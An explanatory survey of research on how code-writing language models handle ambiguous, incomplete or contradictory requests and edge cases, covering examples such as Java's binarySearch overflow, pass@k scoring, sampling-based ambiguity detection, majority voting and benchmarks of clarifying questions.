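# Language Models, Unclear Specifications and Edge Cases in Programming: What They Can Do and Why the Limits Are Disputed

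## What a specification leaves open, and what an edge case is

Code-writing language models are AI systems, trained on large collections of text and source code, that can turn a description of a program into code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early one, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote single Python functions from short English descriptions. Its successors edit whole code bases. Two old difficulties of programming remain. A request rarely covers everything the program must do, and a program that handles ordinary inputs can still fail on unusual ones.

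A specification is any statement of what a program must do, from a sentence of English to a logical formula. Intent is what the person asking wants the program to do, whether or not they wrote it down. Most of the trouble comes from differences between the specification and the intent.

### One request, several programs

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives a small example: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number. Another expects [1, 3, 4], because 2 had a duplicate and so both 2s should go. Each reading has a short, clean Python function:

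```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):      # keep one copy of each number
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

def remove_duplicates(numbers):      # drop every number that repeats
    return [x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]
```

Neither function looks wrong, and no amount of staring at the code will show which one the person wanted. One assertion, a line that halts the program if it is false, decides between them:

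```python
assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 3, 4]
```

The function that keeps one copy fails this check, and the other passes. If the person had written [1, 2, 3, 4] on the right-hand side, the results would be reversed. The assertion adds information about what the person wants that was not in the request.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, put the situation in symbols. Write d for the request, I(d) for the set of programs that satisfy it, and P* for the intended program. Then

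I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}, with P* ∈ I(d).

The request is underspecified if I(d) contains at least two programs that give different outputs for some valid input. Differences in code that never affect the output do not count. A programmer, human or machine, sees only d and has to find P*. The notation assumes that the person's words are compatible with what they want. If someone writes "ascending" but wants descending order, P* is outside I(d), and even a program that follows d exactly will not do what they want.

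I(d) is usually larger than it looks. For example, keeping the last copy of each number instead of the first turns the example list into [1, 3, 2, 4]. Lahiri also writes a more general check for the person who wants repeated numbers gone. Its two assertions require that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. They rule out keeping one copy of a repeated number, but still allow [4, 3, 1] and even [1, 1, 3, 4], since neither restricts the order of the result or repeats within it. Adding to a specification shrinks I(d), but shrinking it to a single behaviour takes care, which is a difficulty for Lahiri's larger proposal to translate intent into checkable statements automatically.

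### Ambiguous, incomplete, contradictory

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, sort unclear requests by three defects that are common in software requirements generally.

An ambiguous request has more than one interpretation. "Remove duplicates" is one case. Richter and Papadakis take another from MBPP, a public collection of beginner-level Python problems, where the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes types:

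```python
max_value([3, 7.5, "a"])     # 7.5, the largest number? Or 3, the largest integer?
```

The tests that come with the problem accept only the largest integer.

An incomplete request does not define the response to every class of input that can occur. Larbi and colleagues' example starts from a request for a function that takes a list of integers and returns a new list in ascending order, and cuts it down to "takes a list and returns a sorted version":

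```python
return sorted(items)                  # ascending
return sorted(items, reverse=True)    # descending, and also "a sorted version"
```

If a request to sort a list doesn't give the order, most programmers would guess ascending and be right. An incomplete specification does no harm when convention fills the gap, which is why people can work from short requests.

A contradictory request contains statements that conflict. Java's standard library supplies a real one. Its binarySearch method looks for a value in a sorted array by checking the middle element, discarding the half that cannot hold the value, and repeating. A bug report in the tracker of the project that develops Java, OpenJDK's *javadoc for java.util.Arrays.binarySearch(Object[],Object) is unclear* (1999), pointed to two rules in the method's documentation. Under one, searching an unsorted array had an undefined result.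 Under the other, searching an array of elements that Java cannot compare with each other, such as strings and integers, raised an error called ClassCastException. But an array of strings and integers has no sorted order, so both rules apply to it:

```java
Object[] a = {"a", 1, "b"};
Arrays.binarySearch(a, 1);   // meets the 1 at once and returns its position
Arrays.binarySearch(a, 2);   // goes on to compare "b" with 2 and raises the error
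```

The person who filed the report had noticed that whether the error occurred depended on what the elements were and where they were in the array. Java's maintainers later settled the question by making the result for such an array undefined, according to the Java documentation's *Class Arrays* page for a more recent version.

No program can satisfy a contradictory request taken literally, so I(d) is empty. Richter and Papadakis avoid this result by counting each way of resolving the conflict as an interpretation. The types of defect overlap in other places too. Richter and Papadakis classify the mixed-list problem as ambiguity, but it also fails Larbi and colleagues' definition of completeness, as nearly any one-sentence request would.

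### Edge cases

An edge case is an unusual or boundary input on which a program that otherwise works may fail. The same binarySearch method contained a famous one for about nine years. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, tells the story against himself, since he wrote the code. To find the middle of the stretch still under search, between positions low and high, he used the obvious formula:

```java
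int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

The largest number Java's int type can hold is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps around to a negative number, and half of that number is not a valid array position.

The bug report, OpenJDK (2004), includes a short program that triggers the fault. It creates an array of 1,100,000,000 entries, all 0 except for a 1 at the last position, 1,099,999,999, and searches for the 1. The first five midpoints are correct. At the sixth, low is 1,065,625,000 and high is 1,099,999,999. Their sum, 2,165,624,999, is about 18 million over the limit, and the program crashes when it tries to read position −1,064,671,149. The fault cannot occur on small arrays. Bloch puts the threshold at 2³⁰ elements, but it is one higher, because two positions in an array of exactly 2³⁰ elements add up to at most 2³¹ − 2, which still fits. Computing the midpoint as low + (high −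 low) / 2 removes the problem.

Bloch had not been careless. Jon Bentley used an equivalent line in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, in a binary search that he had both proved correct and tested. His proof assumed that the line sets the midpoint to the average of the two positions. This is true of mathematical integers, but it fails for machine integers when the sum of the positions overflows.

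The specification did determine the correct answer for the giant array. According to the Java documentation, the method returns the position of the value if the array contains it, with no exemption for large arrays. Anyone could have deduced the failure from that rule and the size limit of an int. But the specification leaves the answer open when several elements equal the value, with "no guarantee which one will be found." In a search of [1, 2, 2, 2, 3] for 2, positions 1, 2 and 3 are all correct answers, counting from zero. A colleague who needs the first of them but asks only for "a binary search" hasn't stated that requirement.

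An edge case is overlooked if the specification determines the right answer but the programmer missed the input, and undecided if nobody ever decided on an answer. Handling an overlooked case takes reasoning, to find the input and work out what should happen. An undecided case requires information from the person who made the request, or from something they or their colleagues wrote elsewhere. Noticing that a case is undecided also takes reasoning, because English requests, unlike Java's documentation, seldom mark what they leave open.

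Sometimes the missing information does not exist yet. Suppose the list passed to remove_duplicates contains both 1 and 1.0. Python treats them as equal, so a function that keeps one copy of each value silently drops whichever comes second. The person who asked for the function may never have considered whether 1 and 1.0 count as duplicates. In that case P* itself is unsettled, which the notation above does not show.

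### How researchers grade code, and what a pass is worth

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is right. It may be a suite of tests, a reference program, or the person who made the request. Researchers used to judge generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues argued against this, because a great many programs behave like the reference without resembling it. In their data, programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher on textual similarity than programs that behaved the same.

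So they ran the code. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and an attempt counts only if it passes all the tests for its problem. Tests that grade a solution and that the model does not see are hidden tests. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved by a single attempt. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n samples per problem, count the c samples that pass, and average over the problems:

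pass@k = average of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the probability that all k picks are failures. For k = 1 the bracket reduces to c/n. If 50 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. But the higher figure assumes an oracle that picks out a correct sample, which a person using a coding tool does not normally have. Pass@1 is therefore closer to that person's experience. It remains a standard measure and is the primary metric in *CodeForge-MA* (2026).

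Much current work concerns coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. Software around the model sends it the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies either with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a directory, or with a message to the user. After a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one request. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead, which either reports finished work or contains a question. An agent can therefore look up missing information and test its code before it answers, but the basic loop does not require either.

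To grade agents, researchers often use past changes to real software projects. They give the agent the description of a change, then run new tests to check the requested feature and regression tests to check that whatever worked before still works. SWE-Bench Pro, the subject of OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, works this way.

Passing all the tests does not prove a program correct. If T is the set of test inputs, a pass shows at best that the program agrees with P* on every input in T, and there are nearly always inputs outside T. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval and corrected some of its reference solutions. With the added tests, pass@1 for the same programs fell by up to 19.3% across the models evaluated.

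Java's maintainers ran into the same limit with binarySearch. Buchholz (2006) wrote the regression test for the overflow bug, *Big.java*, and noted in a comment that a proper test "requires too much memory" (1.6 gigabytes for the simplest kind of array and 13 for another). The test therefore uses arrays of 1,071 (2¹⁰ + 47) elements by default. The faulty formula works at that size, so the default run would still pass if someone put the old bug back.

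Researchers disagree about why language models fail in this area. Some failures come from the task itself. If a request allows two behaviours and nothing available to the model settles which is wanted, even a capable model can only guess. Other failures come from faulty benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have hidden tests that enforce requirements missing from the description, which lowers scores, and others have tests so thin that incomplete work passes, which raises them. An earlier OpenAI audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, found material defects in 59.4% of 138 problems, but the auditors had picked problems that one model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower. The models themselves also cause some failures. Larbi and colleagues found that the models they tested could not reliably tell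 clear descriptions from unclear ones, and a model that does not detect a gap is unlikely to ask about it. Training can improve the models, and pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Benchmark designers can repair their tests. Missing information, however, has to be supplied in the request, in the surrounding code or in reply to a question, and the dispute is largely about how many of the remaining failures are due to missing information.

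## How a model settles on one reading of an unclear request

A language model that doesn't ask about an underspecified request still returns a program, and the program usually runs. Larbi and colleagues found that models given unclear descriptions still wrote code that ran without errors, but much of it did not do what the task required. The person therefore seldom sees a crash that would reveal that the model guessed, and nothing in the code marks where it did.

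Sending an unclear request again sometimes reveals that the model guessed at its meaning. A model writes text in small pieces and picks each piece at random, using probabilities it has computed, so the same request can produce programs that behave differently. (A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary.) Several methods for detecting unclear requests depend on this variation.

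### Comparing programs by what they do

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, set out the basic method in four steps:

1. The model writes a few test inputs for the request, under instructions to include difficult and unusual ones.
2. An ordinary program turns these into many more by making small changes that suit each data type, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
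3. The model writes several programs for the same request, and each of them runs on every input.
4. Programs whose outputs match on every input form a group. A single group counts as a sign that the request is clear. If there are more, the model compares programs from different groups, works out what they disagree about, and asks the user.

The two functions for removing duplicates return the same output on [1, 2, 3] but different outputs on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], so the method puts them in separate groups. It detects the ambiguity only if at least one test input contains a repeated number and the sampled programs include both kinds of function.

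Mu and colleagues explicitly assume that programs written from a clear request will behave the same even if their code looks different, while those written from an unclear request will behave differently. This holds often enough to be useful. When ten people answered the clarifying questions, GPT-4's pass@1 on a cleaned-up version of MBPP rose from 70.96% to 80.80%.

SpecFix, a tool by Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, uses the same groups to rewrite the request without asking anyone. It measures how spread out the samples are by their semantic entropy,

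SE = − Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. If all samples behave alike, the entropy is zero. One request was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels." Only 10% of the programs that the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote for it did both in order, as intended, and the other 90% swapped the case of the consonants alone. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.47. SpecFix looks for programs that agree with any worked example in the request, repairs some if there are none, and then has the model find a small change of wording that favours them. Here the word "Additionally" between the two instructions was enough to make every sample correct. SpecFix changed about 24% of the requests in extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, which raised overall pass@1 by 4.3 percentage points.

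Jia and colleagues also found a case where every sample settled on the same wrong reading. The request asked for a program to delete repeating connections from a graph, which, like removing duplicates, could mean keeping one copy of each or none. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept one copy, although an example in the request showed that every repeated connection should be deleted. The entropy was zero, so the rule in ClarifyGPT would have classed the request as clear. SpecFix detected the problem only because all 20 programs failed the example.

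### When all the samples agree

Richter and Papadakis set out to measure how common this is. In semantic collapse, repeated samples from a model all behave alike although the request allows several behaviours. Collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is what the person wanted and detrimental if it is not, and the samples look equally unanimous in both cases. The test for collapse amounts to this:

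```python
def check_collapse(request, inputs, k):
    first = model(request)               # the first sampled program
    for _ in range(k - 1):
        new = model(request)
        if any(new(x) != first(x) for x in inputs):
            return "second behaviour found"
    return "collapsed"
```

Sampling stops at the first disagreement, so only the collapsed requests use up the whole budget of k samples.

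They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all released in 2025, on 378 MBPP problems, all of HumanEval and 182 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The contest problems were too new for the models to have trained on them. Each benchmark also had versions with deliberately altered descriptions. Larbi and colleagues had rewritten the MBPP descriptions to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The altered HumanEval and LiveCodeBench descriptions came from *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), which used a model to remove one requirement from each. The tests stayed the same, so the correct program was still the one the original description called for.

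Damage did make the samples more varied. The chance that two samples for a task differ on a random test input rose by a factor of 2.79 on average. But the average hides a large number of tasks where nothing varied. With ten samples per task, between 50% and 73% of the damaged MBPP tasks collapsed, depending on the model and the type of damage. Many of those collapses were detrimental, meaning that all ten programs failed. The rates of detrimental collapse for GPT-4.1-mini were:

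| Benchmark | Original descriptions | Damaged descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 11.1% | 23.0% (ambiguous), 32.3% (incomplete), 49.7% (contradictory) |
| HumanEval | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.4% | 31.9% |

Across the three models, the rates on original descriptions were about 3% for HumanEval, 10% to 16% for MBPP and 18% to 32% for LiveCodeBench. On damaged MBPP descriptions, the rates ranged from 23% to 55%.

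The LiveCodeBench figures are weak evidence about unclear requests. Contest problems are hard, and a model that keeps choosing the same wrong algorithm for a clear problem also counts as a detrimental collapse. That would explain why damaging the descriptions made no difference on LiveCodeBench. On the damaged MBPP tasks, an answer counts as wrong if it doesn't match the original description, which the model never saw. A model that picks another reading of an ambiguous sentence hasn't necessarily reasoned badly, but picking the same reading every time is a problem because the answers then give no sign that the sentence was ambiguous.

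Undamaged problems can have this fault too. In the mixed-list problem, MBPP/294, the two readings are:

```python
def max_value(items):                    # largest number
    return max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, (int, float)))

def max_value(items):                    # largest integer
    return max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, int))
```

Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose the first, which fails the tests. A human programmer could easily have made the same choice. The comparison also depends heavily on its inputs, because the two functions agree on [3, 9, "a"] and differ only on lists where the largest number is not an integer.

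Methods that wait for samples to disagree fail when the samples collapse onto one reading. Richter and Papadakis simulated a ClarifyGPT-style dialogue in which GPT-4.1-mini asked questions and a second model, which knew the intended program, answered them. On ambiguous MBPP tasks, the pass rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. At the start, 23.0% of tasks had already collapsed onto a wrong reading, and the model asked no questions about them. By the end of the dialogues, 48.7% of tasks had settled on a wrong program. The questions covered only points on which the samples differed, so they could address an edge-case detail while all the samples shared a more basic mistake.

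Other evidence is more favorable to sampling. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, wrote ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks and sampled five programs per task from each of several models. On their HumanEval tasks, ambiguity doubled the share of pairs of GPT-4 programs that differed on at least one test result, from 14% to 28%. The other 72% of pairs still had the same results, which is consistent with widespread collapse. Pooling programs from different models produces more disagreement, but that disagreement is a weaker sign of ambiguity. On tasks from another benchmark, BigCodeBench, pooled programs differed in 57% of pairs when the request was ambiguous and in 51% when it was clear.

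The variety of a model's samples can also be compared with human judgements of ambiguity. *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) labelled 57% of 155 plotting tasks from a benchmark as ambiguous, although the benchmark's creators had meant them to be unambiguous. Sample variety matched these labels less well than measures built specifically for ambiguity did. However, the study compared the structure of the sampled code and not its behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about methods like ClarifyGPT.

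### How many identical samples are enough

Suppose that each sample has probability ε of behaving differently from the usual program. The chance that k samples in a row all miss the alternatives is (1 − ε)ᵏ. To keep that chance at or below δ, Richter and Papadakis use

k = ⌈ log δ / log(1 − ε) ⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ε and δ both at 0.05, log 0.05 / log 0.95 is 58.4, so k is 59. If 59 samples all behave alike, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of further samples would behave differently.

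Their default of ten samples is much weaker, ruling out only alternatives with a combined probability above about 26% at the same confidence. The correct reading of the vowel request, which turned up in 10% of samples, would be missing from all ten samples about 35% of the time. So some of the measured collapse comes from small samples. When they raised the budget to 25 samples, the share of ambiguous MBPP tasks on which Qwen3-32B collapsed fell from 73.0% to 23.8%. Detrimental collapse fell less in the case they broke down by budget, GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP, from 11.1% to 8.5%.

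Larger sampling budgets are affordable for a single function. One round of the 378 MBPP tasks cost about $1.30 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 59 rounds would cost about $77, or 20 cents per task. Getting ε down to 1% takes about 300 samples per task and would cost $391 in total, or about $1 per task, which adds up over thousands of functions.

However many samples are drawn, agreement among them does not show that the programs are correct. Fifty-nine matching programs establish that the model is consistent on the inputs tried, at the temperature used. If it writes the largest-number version of MBPP/294 every time, a thousand more samples will confirm that this is its reading, but not that the person wanted the largest integer.

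Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, avoids collapse by having the model write programs that disagree on purpose. The model first lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that point, and software runs both to find an input on which their outputs differ. The person then chooses between the two outputs. In a test on 40 tasks, each with one open point planted in it, the method found an input that separated the two readings for 92.5% of the points. The rate was the same for both models tested.

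The listing step works because models can often name an ambiguity when told to look for one. In a smaller trial on ten of the tasks, Mitsui had a model review the specification together with finished code and tests, and it mentioned the planted ambiguity in 4 of 30 reviews. When the instructions directed the review at the requirement itself, it mentioned the ambiguity in all 30. This suggests that the model can identify the alternative readings, but that ordinary code writing doesn't prompt it to do so. But the reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of the points concerned the planted ambiguity, so someone has to decide which of the others are worth a person's time.

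### Shared mistakes and majority voting

Human programmers also converge on the same wrong behaviour. In the 1980s some safety-critical systems used N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority output. This is only as reliable as promised if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

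Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently, and on two inputs eight failed together. Some supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating what the experiment had done.

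Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier project had already debugged, and in their opinion none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in it. More than one programmer, for example, forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. So people working separately can agree on a wrong answer even when the specification is clear, because they find the same parts hard. An unclear sentence is another source of agreement if most readers interpret it the same way.

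Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They had coding agents write 69 programs, using 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 that passed 200 screening tests. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused two or more of these programs to fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from a geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. Fewer failures came from a real ambiguity about how to compare angles in borderline cases.

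Majority voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Much of the improvement comes from one program with 10,469 failures, and leaving it out would by itself lower the average for single programs to about 173. Voting removes errors made by only one program but keeps those that two of the three share, so some groups still failed 419 times.

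Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern on 224 contest-style problems with precise specifications. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance, compared with 72% on edge cases.

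Voting among samples from one model can fail on an unclear request even if the samples are independent. If each sample has a 70% chance of following the intended reading, a majority of five follows it about 84% of the time. If the chance is 10%, as with the vowel request, the majority follows it less than 1% of the time, which is worse than a single sample. Voting increases the chance of getting whichever reading is already more likely. It works well for removing occasional slips, but it can't show that the more likely reading is wrong.

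### How often the default reading is right

A model usually acts on its preferred reading, so it matters how often that is the reading the user wanted. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reliably meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. The study collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements and left out the other ten. A requirement counted as guessed if the outputs met it more than 98% of the time without being instructed to. By this strict standard, three models guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements. The strongest, OpenAI's o3-mini, guessed 44.7%.

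Format requirements were the easiest to guess, at 70.7%. Conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, were much harder, at 22.9%. They are the study's closest equivalent to edge cases. The outputs were prose, so these percentages may not carry over to programs.

For code, dividing a model's pass@1 on damaged descriptions by its pass@1 on the originals gives a rough estimate. In Richter and Papadakis's results, the three models kept between 43% and 55% of their original score on ambiguous and incomplete MBPP tasks, and about 15% on contradictory ones. On HumanEval and LiveCodeBench they kept 85% to 95%. The older benchmarks may overstate the models' ability, because the original problems could have been in the training data, which would let the models fill in what the damaged text left out.

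Results differ between the benchmarks largely because of what else the requests contain. Akli and colleagues show a contest problem that asks for the smallest possible sum of n "distinct positive" integers, no two of which add up to k. They removed the words "distinct positive" but left an example in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18 (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6). If repeats were allowed, five 1s would give 5, so a careful reader can recover the missing words from the example. Across ten models, removing or blurring information in LiveCodeBench descriptions fixed about as many programs as it broke. In one of the improved cases, Akli and colleagues think a numerical limit next to a warning about overflow had been steering the model toward a familiar but wrong formula. On HumanEval, where descriptions are short, such changes fixed only 40 programs for every 100 they broke.

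A model's defaults can also be right when its account of them is wrong. *SWE-Clar* (2026) evaluates agents that question a client and then build the software, grading their answers about each requirement separately from their code. When an agent's answer was wrong or missing, the code still passed the tests for that requirement 34% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. In one case, the answer left out what a filter should return when nothing matches, but the code handled it correctly.

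Good defaults are less dependable over time than stated requirements. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that updates reduced compliance with unstated requirements by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One 2024 update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write outputs that were easy to skim. A similar change in a coding model could alter which copy of a duplicate its programs keep, and so the order of the results. People who had never mentioned the order, because it had always come out right, would have no reason to check it.

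## When models ask, and whether the questions help

A model can ask what the person wants instead of relying on its default reading of the request. The question helps only if the model detects that the request leaves something open, asks for the missing detail, and writes code that follows the answer.

Models fail at each of these steps. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares three responses to a request that used the vague word "organize" to mean "sort". GPT-5 Coder asked whether it meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to get to the order. CodeLlama-70B asked nothing and sorted the items by ID in ascending order.

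HumanEvalComm, an earlier benchmark by Wu and Fard, tests whether models ask good questions about HumanEval problems that need clarification. Most models seldom asked them. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (Wu, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained specifically to ask. Its rate of good questions reached 51.93%, more than double the rate of the comparison models. But HumanEvalComm does not record which detail is missing from each problem, so it can't show what kinds of gap models overlook.

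### Deleting details from contest problems

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 419 LiveCodeBench problems. Two doctoral students deleted information from each problem, leaving one gap in 199 tasks, two in 169 and three in 51. For every gap they wrote a key question whose answer was the deleted information. They sorted the gaps into ten types: terminology, behaviour, edge cases, indices and ranges, order of operations, output format, comparison rules (such as how to break ties), units, the contents of collections, and numerical precision.

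At each turn, the model under test either asks one question or writes its program. GPT-4o judges whether the question matches a key question. If it does, the model gets the answer. Otherwise, it gets a reply that the point is not ambiguous, even if it asked a sensible question that the students had not thought of.

Fang and colleagues compared pass@1 in four conditions: the complete description, the damaged description without questions, the damaged description with the model's own questions and the answers to them, and the damaged description with all the key questions and answers (the oracle condition). Damage lowered the scores of all six models. Their own questions recovered some of the loss, and the oracle condition recovered more, bringing scores to only slightly below those for the complete description. So the models could mostly use the answers once they had them, but they failed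 more at noticing gaps and asking about them.

| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | ORA | pass@1, own questions | pass@1, complete description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
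| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

The scores in the last two columns probably come from different sets of problems. The benchmark also includes 80 complete tasks, and every score in the last column matches a whole number of tasks out of 80. With one attempt per task, scores of 35.0% and 50.0% are impossible on 419 tasks. The drops of 7.8 to 19.8 points therefore mix the effect of missing information with any difference in difficulty between the two sets.

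TKQR, the turn-discounted key question rate, rewards a model for asking key questions early:

TKQR = [ Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to n ] ÷ [ Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to min(n, K) ]

Here n is the number of questions the model asks, K is the number of key questions, and hᵢ is 1 if question i matches a key question that the model has not asked before, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task has two key questions, and the model asks them at turns 2 and 3 after a first question that matches neither. The numerator is 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂4 = 0.631 + 0.5 = 1.131. The denominator is the best possible total, 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so the score is about 0.69.

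The bottom sum stops at n if the model asks fewer than K questions. A model that asks one good question about a task with three gaps and then writes code scores 1/1 = 1, although it has missed two of the gaps. To catch this, Fang and colleagues added optimal round adherence,

ORA = exp( −(n − K)² / 2σ² ), with σ ≈ 0.425K,

which is 1 when the number of questions is right and falls to 0.5 when it is off by half of K. The model that stopped after one question out of three scores 0.29. But ORA only counts questions, so three irrelevant ones would score 1. A model has to do well on both measures to show that it closed the gaps.

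The paper is inconsistent about whether to count the final round, in which the model writes its code. For ORA, it defines K as the number of key questions plus one, to allow for that round, but defines n as the number of rounds in which the model asks questions. Under these definitions, a model that asked exactly the right question about a single gap would score 0.5, and a needless second question would raise its score to 1. The published scores instead fit a count that leaves the coding round out of both K and n. They don't fit the stated definitions, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.22 with 0.29 questions per task, which could have given it a score of at most about 0.20. They also don't fit a count that includes the coding round in both K and n, since a model that never asked anything would then average 0.38.

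By that count, the tasks needed 1.65 questions on average, and most models asked fewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more, but most of its questions were not about the gaps, so it failed mainly at choosing what to ask. On tasks with one gap, the best model asked the key question 30% of the time. On tasks with two gaps, no model asked both key questions more than 8% of the time. Of the five models run without reasoning, three asked about every gap in numerical precision, but none asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules. Some of these types of gap probably have only a few examples, so the percentages are rough.

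Fang and colleagues conclude that reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, helps models write code more than it helps them detect gaps. They tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its score on complete descriptions rose from 48.8% to 50.0%, or one more task out of 80. On damaged descriptions, its score fell by 3.9 points and it asked slightly fewer questions. These results are some evidence that reasoning did not help this model ask questions, but very little evidence that it improved the code.

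Some of the deletions did not create a real gap. One problem starts with a stack of 100 cards and has at most 100 steps, each of which either adds a card or removes the top one. The students deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack would never be empty when a card had to be removed. That sentence was redundant, because 100 steps can't remove more than 100 cards. The model's program crashed because it started with an empty stack, contrary to the first line of the request. Another problem was to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The students deleted only a worked example, and the model added the whole string in reverse, which turns ABC into ABCCBA instead of ABCBA. In both cases the remaining text determined the right behaviour and the models reasoned badly about it, though Fang and colleagues present them as failures to clarify. It is unclear how many of the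 419 tasks are like this, but on those that are, a model gets a low score for not asking an unnecessary question.

### Agents that can look before they ask

A coding agent can search the project's files for missing information before asking the user. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which start from reports of problems in real Python projects. They instructed GPT-4o to write a vague summary of each report, leaving out whatever an agent would need to solve the problem. GPT-4o also played the person who had filed the report and answered the agents' questions from the full text.

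To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave them either the full report or the summary and allowed them to ask questions. The wording of that permission ranged from neutral to calling questions essential for success. The table gives the share of summaries on which the agent asked nothing (missed) and the share of full reports on which it asked a question (needless).

| Model | Missed, neutral wording | Needless, neutral wording | Missed, strong wording | Needless, strong wording |
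|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

These results are poor, even though the test was easy because the summaries were obviously vaguer than the full reports. Stronger wording made Claude Sonnet 4 more accurate, but it mostly made Llama 3.1 ask about everything, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

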